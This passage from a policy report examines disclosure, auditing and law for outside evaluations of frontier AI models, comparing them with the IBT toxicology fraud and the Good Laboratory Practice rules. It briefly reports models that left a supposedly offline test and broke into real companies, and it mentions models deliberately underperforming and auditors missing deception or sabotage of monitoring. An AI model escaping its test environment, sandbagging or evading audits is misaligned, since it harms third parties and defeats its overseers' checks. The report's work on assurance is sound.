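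None of the five proposals would have revealed the internet connection in Irregular's tests. The playbook, for example, asks what tools the model could use, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the connection until late July 2026, so an honest answer would still have been wrong. The International Network comes closest to preventing the fault, because it advises evaluators to switch off internet access where it is not essential, start with small trial runs, and read the transcripts of failed or odd runs. But this advice is about how to run a test rather than what to disclose, and the document it appears in leaves most questions about testing agents to other guides.

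A disclosure form would have worked differently in the two cases because it can collect only what the people filling it in already know. Epoch knew who was paying it, so a direct question would have forced it to name OpenAI, admit that it could not, or lie. The open connection at Irregular could go unreported without anyone concealing it.

A form can do better if someone has to check before answering. Suppose 10% of supposedly offline test environments are connected to the internet, and evaluators notice and fix one in five of these faults in the ordinary course of their work. If every evaluator honestly reports what it believes, the chance that an unrepaired environment described as offline is really connected is

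(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8%.

Now suppose the form asks for the result of a connection test, in which the evaluator tries to reach an outside address from every machine before the first run. If this catches 95% of the faults, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.6%.

The disclosure form should include the question "How did you check that the machines were offline, and when?" instead of "Were the machines offline?" This works only for faults that somebody has thought of, so the list of required checks will grow mostly by adding checks for faults that have already occurred.

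Misunderstandings are easier to catch if the developer and the outside evaluator answer the same questions separately. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, which saves time but leaves only one company answering each question. If Anthropic and Irregular had each written down before the test whether the machines could reach the internet, different answers would have exposed the misunderstanding that Anthropic later described. Separate answers would not expose a simple misconfiguration, which OpenAI says was the cause in its own case, because both companies would give the same wrong answer.

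Someone also has to keep the disclosure statement up to date. If an evaluator filled one in before July 2026 and never revised it, it would still describe Irregular's tests as offline. The fields for incidents and corrections matter most after publication, and each needs a date showing when someone last checked it.

### What to withhold, and from whom

Some details of dangerous-capability tests should stay private, such as questions and answers about making a pathogen more infectious.

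The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes selective disclosure, in which the evaluator decides what to release to each of three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can get more sensitive material under controls. The developer may need full details of the weaknesses to fix them. If questions are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator should explain how it created and checked them, perhaps with invented examples.

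McCaslin and colleagues add a check on this discretion. A developer may leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. They also show how little a redaction has to remove. In a sample question about modifying a pathogen, they black out the pathogen's name, the genes and the procedures, but leave in the general task and the approximate length of the larger deleted passages. They add that the question was harder than about half of those in the test, so readers can tell how demanding the test was without seeing the details needed to pass it.

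The value of the outside statement depends on its wording. "We have received the omitted material" shows only that the material was delivered. "We have read the omitted material, and it does not weaken the report's conclusion" is much more useful, but it requires an expert who has time to read the material and is free to disagree in public. A developer should not be able to approach one body after another until one agrees to sign.

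How much to publish about methods is still an open question, and UK AISI lists it as one after a discussion of evaluation practice. This uncertainty hardly affects the fields in the table. A developer that cites safety to omit a funder's name or the number of discarded runs should have to explain why disclosing it would be dangerous.

Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may train on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes keeping some questions private and comparing the model's scores on the private and public parts. It does not settle on what proportion to keep private, but argues that the proportion has to be large, since a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. McCaslin and colleagues require one example question with a sample answer. This does little harm, because the evaluator can drop that question from future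 tests. The rest of a disclosure statement covers the people and conditions behind the test and does not reveal any questions.

### The cost to small evaluators

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that small organizations may not have the resources to write a thorough report, and the International Network does not say which tasks these evaluators should prioritize. An evaluator with three days to test a model might reasonably prefer to spend the last day on more runs than on a thorough report.

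Some fields in a disclosure statement take much more work to complete than others. An evaluator already knows who paid it, which model version it received and how long it had, and it can reuse a paragraph on its funding in later reports. Technical fields can be much more expensive. To report how far human graders agree, for example, an evaluator must pay at least two experts to mark the same answers. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this burden by asking mainly about existing practices. They found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, and supply a three-page template.

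A sensible compromise is to require the short statement from everyone and vary the technical detail with the stakes, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests. A test that a developer cites as a reason to release a model calls for full technical detail, while a student's experiment with a public model does not. The developer can fill in the fields on the model version, its own review and its redactions, as long as the evaluator can correct the answers.

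### Disclosure as an excuse

Disclosing a conflict of interest might make an evaluator feel free to act on it. After stating that "the developer paid for this work", the evaluator may feel that it has dealt with the conflict, and readers may trust it more for its candour, even though the payment gives it as much reason to please the developer as before.

Factories in Gujarat openly chose and paid their own pollution auditors, but this openness achieved little by itself, and the audits became more accurate only after researchers changed the auditors' incentives.

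The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that disclosure lets readers judge whether a result needs further independent testing. This holds for a government or large customer that can arrange another test. Most readers cannot arrange one, and they have no good way to work out how much an evaluator's fee should lower their confidence in a score.

Some arrangements should therefore be off limits even when disclosed. Payment that depends on the result is the clearest example, and both OpenAI and Apollo Research already rule it out. An employee who owns shares in a developer should not score its models. For conflicts that are harder to avoid, such as an ordinary fee or free use of a model, the form should ask what the evaluator did about them. If an evaluator discloses only that the developer paid, readers have a reason to worry but nothing to check. The evaluator could add, for example, that it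 was paid in full before the first run and that a second evaluator repeated a fifth of the tests.

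## Audits and laws that would check the disclosures

An evaluator can give false answers on a disclosure form, and readers will not find out unless someone with access to the records checks the answers against them. American regulators learned this in the 1970s from a scandal in toxicology, where manufacturers paid private laboratories to test their products.

### Industrial Bio-Test and the rules that followed

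Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, was then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of those done by the country's private laboratories. Its clients sent the results to regulators as evidence that their products were safe.

IBT fabricated some of the data. It ran two-year rat studies of PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, for its largest customer, Monsanto. Staff let dead rats decompose until no pathologist could examine them, and replaced them with live rats without recording the change. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later testified that his superior, Paul Wright, made up body weights for periods with no records. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto in 1970 and returned in 1972 as Monsanto's toxicology manager. In 1975, IBT drafted a report that called one PCB product "slightly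 tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT did.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study in 1976 and began to look at others. In 1983 a federal court convicted Wright and two other former IBT managers of fraud. The indictment focused on an antibacterial ingredient in soap, so the account of the PCB studies is based largely on testimony and company documents from later lawsuits.

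Nobody has accused Irregular of inventing data, but its case resembles IBT's because each laboratory served many clients, so a problem inside it cast doubt on all their evidence. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, wrote in a submission to the European Food Safety Authority that the IBT fraud called into question the safety of 15% of the pesticides used in the United States.

The FDA responded with the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, issued in December 1978 and effective in June 1979. The FDA said its inspections had shown that some safety studies were not conducted acceptably. The rules cover manufacturers' own laboratories as well as contractors. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) records that people from about 149 sponsors' laboratories and 68 contractors' laboratories attended briefings on the rules.

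| Part | What the rules require | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Study director | One named scientist answers for a study's conduct, analysis and report, and signs any later amendment | A named person who explains and corrects the result |
| Quality assurance unit | Staff with no part in the study inspect it while it runs, compare the report with the raw data, and sign a statement of when they inspected | A colleague outside the test team who checks the network settings and recounts the score |
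| Master schedule | The laboratory lists every study with its sponsor, director and status | A list of every commissioned test, published or not |
| Raw data | The laboratory archives the original records, usually for two to five years | Complete logs, including those of discarded runs |
| Inspection | The FDA may examine the laboratory and its records, and disregards studies from one that refuses | A public body that can read the logs |
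| Disqualification | The FDA can stop accepting a laboratory's studies and re-examine applications that relied on earlier ones | A review of every system card that cites a discredited evaluator |

An inspector who has a laboratory's master schedule can count the studies the laboratory ran for each client and ask what happened to any that are missing, but no outsider can do this for AI evaluations.

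GLP also puts duties on the client. A company that suspends or drops a laboratory during a study for a product application must tell the FDA why, in writing, within 15 working days. The FDA can then ask who else uses that laboratory.

GLP did not end fraud. ENSSER points to a second scandal, at Craven Labs in the 1990s, and argues that the rules do not guarantee a study's scientific quality. That is correct, because inspectors check whether a laboratory followed its plan, and the plan itself may be poor. The rules also depend on an agency willing to enforce them. The watchdog group POGO complained to the head of the FDA's medical device centre about the centre's apparent decision not to enforce GLP.

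GLP has force mainly because companies need the FDA's approval to sell a drug, and the FDA can refuse to consider a bad study. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so a developer whose evaluator has lost all credibility can still sell the model.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from reading a company's documents to inspecting its computers without warning. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers don't confuse the two. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

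| Level | Length and cost | Access | Independence | Can detect | Can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Use of several model versions, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Standard conflict-of-interest disclosures | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
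| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data; unredacted safety documents; decision records; interviews across the company | Accredited auditors, cooling-off periods, varied income, disclosed contract terms | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Model weights, all training data, internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Payment from someone other than the developer; an oversight body that reads the unredacted report | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion; sabotage of the monitoring itself |
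| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several teams with no shared dependencies; probably government involvement | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, the last two only with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and others work for firms in AI insurance and product certification. All of these organizations could gain business if audits became standard, which is a reason to be cautious about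 the timetable, but the classification is still useful.

The terms of Apollo's four-month pilot with OpenAI come close to AAL-2 in length and in access to code, data and checkpoints. They fall short on interviews because OpenAI chooses the staff Apollo meets.

Audits could also settle some old disputes, depending on their level. OpenAI says it did not train on the FrontierMath problems, and an audit could provide better evidence than a verbal promise. An AAL-2 auditor could search samples of the training data for the problems, and an AAL-3 auditor could search all of it.

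Irregular's faulty tests are harder to catch because an audit of a developer examines the developer rather than its outside evaluators. Anthropic's records described the machines as offline, so an auditor who compared the system card with those records would have found no discrepancy. The auditor would also have needed access to Irregular's machines to discover the open connection. Of the four levels, only AAL-4 explicitly addresses a shared source of error, by using separate teams with no common dependencies.

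Brundage and colleagues also want accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. They want auditors to draw an unfavourable inference when a developer refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. They add that a conclusion should lapse when the facts it relies on change. That rule would have given readers some warning that a reassuring finding about an early checkpoint might not apply to the released model.

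### What the laws require

American state laws on frontier AI follow a common template. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and disclose, for each new model, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing those risks.

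Only Illinois also requires an audit. Its bill, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. In September, California's governor signed two laws on auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors.

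The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early.

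The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Evaluator's independence | Access to records | What is published | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
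| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Outside evaluators must be independent and qualified, with exceptions | Adequate access to the model, information and time; full report to the EU's AI Office | A summary, where needed to manage the risks | None in the Code; under the Act, up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
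| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million revenue | No standard | No right for evaluators | Framework; extent of evaluators' involvement | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | No standard | No right for evaluators | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | As in California, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
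| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | No control by the assessed company; no pay that depends on the result | No right of access | The state's criteria; auditors report yearly to the agency and Legislature | Loss of designation | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of controls needed for compliance with state law | No conflicting interests; no auditing of one's own work | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps and keep records for 10 years | Registration details; the audit report goes to the client | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |
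| White House accord | Six signatories | External auditor, with no enforceable standard | No enforceable right | No enforceable duty | None | September 2026 |

The duty to report evaluators' involvement is weaker than it sounds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the requirement as a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing catastrophic risk. A developer could plausibly meet it by writing that two outside organizations had tested the model, without saying what it paid them, which version they tested, or how many runs they discarded. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 would probably meet the requirement.

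SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic could rely on that exception for statements about a test it honestly believed was offline. The rule would not cover the FrontierMath funding, because a mathematics benchmark has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The EU Code addresses provenance most directly. A signatory must explain its choice of evaluator or justify having none, and attach any available reports from the evaluators. But the signatory submits this information to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Customers and researchers who want to know why a developer chose a particular evaluator will still have to ask the developer.

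Two federal measures could add to this list. According to DLA Piper (2026), independent audits are under consideration in the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress. The draft has no legal force. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the administration has also set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the President to publish that process's framework, which the signatories describe as confidential. If the reviewers' standards stay secret, the public will learn very little from a developer's announcement that it has passed a federal review.

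### What an Illinois auditor could check

An Illinois auditor will have better access than most AI evaluators have now. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

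Since the law requires a summary of evaluators' involvement, the auditor can check that summary. If a developer wrote that an outside firm "conducted" a hacking test when the firm only supplied the challenges, the auditor could discover the error from the contract and login records in a day or two. The auditor would have much less reason to check whether the score was right, because the law does not require accurate scores. A developer can also comply fully with its own framework even if that framework is weak.

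The developer publishes a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and sends both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to read it. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would need a reason to sue, which the redactions might hide.

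FDA inspectors could go to the laboratory and compare the report with the raw data. A simple amendment letting the state read any unredacted audit report on request would bring Illinois much closer to GLP without revealing more trade secrets to the public.

The penalties are also small. The cap for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and a far smaller share for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost about the same amount. Avoiding a first fine therefore gives a developer little financial reason to buy a thorough audit, although it might care more about bad publicity.

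### The evaluator falls outside most of the rules

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 impose duties on developers, so an evaluator whose network is faulty breaks none of them. The laws affect an evaluator only through what the developer must disclose or, in Illinois, through the conditions for hiring an auditor.

AB 1405 does regulate auditors, and some of its rules are good. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which includes the text, the auditor must sign and date a statement that it followed the law, and describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. Nobody may audit a system that they designed or operated for the client. Anyone may report misconduct to the state, and an auditor may not punish an employee who does.

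The law would have done less about Paul Wright. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if they worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months, which might have kept him off the PCB studies for his first year. But he could have gone back to Monsanto as soon as he finished an audit, as long as he had not negotiated for the job during it. An earlier version of the bill made individuals and firms wait 12 months before accepting employment with a client, but legislators dropped that rule.

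The register's larger weakness is its definition of an audit. AB 1405 covers checks of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, whereas Irregular's hacking exercises test a model's abilities. A lawyer could argue that such a test is part of the risk assessment SB 53 requires, but under the more natural reading, Irregular, METR and Apollo could run capability tests without registering.

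The California and Illinois laws are also poorly coordinated. California regulates AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one, and SB 813 expressly leaves that choice to them. Illinois requires them to hire one but has no register of auditors, and an Illinois audit probably does not count as an audit under California's definition. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments, which is accurate as long as readers understand that the assessments are voluntary. The law does give developers one incentive to be audited, because a court may consider an audit as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, in a lawsuit over harm.

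None of these instruments expressly requires notice to everyone concerned when one evaluator's fault affects several developers. The state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, in Illinois within 72 hours. But under the definition in SB 53, which the other states closely follow, most such incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic harm. The models that left Irregular's tests broke into real companies, but no injuries have been reported. Even if those break-ins had counted, each developer would have reported only its own, with no report from the evaluator.

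Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations by 24 July 2026. Under a rule like GLP's, if that had counted as suspending a laboratory, a regulator would have received written notice by 14 August at the latest and could have asked Irregular for a list of its other clients. The public did not learn of Google's three incidents until 18 September, five weeks after that deadline.

California could write such a rule without a new agency. AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, adopt further standards of professional conduct. The agency could require an auditor that discovers a serious fault to tell every affected client within a set time, for example five working days, and to post a dated notice on the register naming the faulty test. The Legislature would still have to widen the definition of an audit before the duty could apply to capability tests. The agency should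 also be able to review decisions that relied on a disqualified auditor's work, as the FDA can after it disqualifies a laboratory. Under SB 813, an organization can lose its designation for a misrepresentation in an audit report, but nobody then has to review its earlier reports.

### The case against compulsory audits

Illinois's AI safety law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that no such profession exists. Accountants meet the first requirement and specialised evaluators meet the second.

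The audits would not need an especially large number of people. If ten developers each needed six specialists for four months a year, the work would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. But finding those people would be difficult because the obvious candidates already work for evaluators that test these developers' models. A firm that tested a model should not audit the claims about that test, so each evaluator a developer hires leaves one fewer possible auditor.

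An ordinary auditor can do much of the work, such as reading a contract, finding the invoice, counting the runs in a log and comparing the tested version of a model with the released one. Those checks would cover most of the provenance failures known so far. Auditors would need specialists for harder questions, such as whether a model deliberately did badly, and could hire them as subcontractors. Illinois could start with the factual checks in 2028 and add technical ones as auditors learn to do them.

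Business groups in California raised a similar objection to AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed the bill. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called it premature and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The concern was reasonable, and legislators partly addressed it by delaying the start from 2027 to 2029. But professional standards seldom develop before anyone has done the work. The FDA, for example, wrote its laboratory rules after thousands of studies had shown what could go wrong.

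Cost is a weaker objection for developers than for auditors. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, an AAL-2 audit would cost about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a $5 million audit would cost 1%. Staff time and delay would add to this. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that running the register of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the July 2025 version of the bill. The final law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through fees. If 500 auditors split the full cost, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If only 50 did, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000, which could shut out a small nonprofit. The state could avoid this by setting fees in proportion to an auditor's income.

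The risk of capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they check, is more serious. An Illinois developer still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat until researchers changed it. A ban on financial interests does not remove the auditor's hope of being hired again next year. None of the American laws adopts the Gujarat remedies of assigned auditors and repeat measurements. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organization with a staff member among Brundage's coauthors, as the source of California's bill. Industry support means that the people who wrote the rules had reasons to prefer some versions over others. It does not prove that a law is weak, since an honest developer gains if its rivals have to prove their claims.

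Critics also fear that a poor audit will do more harm than none, because people will stop worrying about a company once they hear that it has passed. IBT's reports had this effect for years. Monsanto was still citing the PCB studies in its safety literature in 1985, two years after the convictions. California has tried to prevent this by requiring a public statement that registration is not an endorsement. But AB 1405 also requires auditors to display their registration number prominently in advertisements, and many customers will take the number for an endorsement.

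Auditors can prevent false assurance by printing the limits of an audit next to its conclusion. They could state the assurance level, the period covered, the records they did not see, and the kinds of deception they could not have detected. At AAL-1, they would also state that they took most of the developer's statements on trust. Companies might be reluctant to publicize that statement, but investors and ministers who read it would know how much the auditors had checked.
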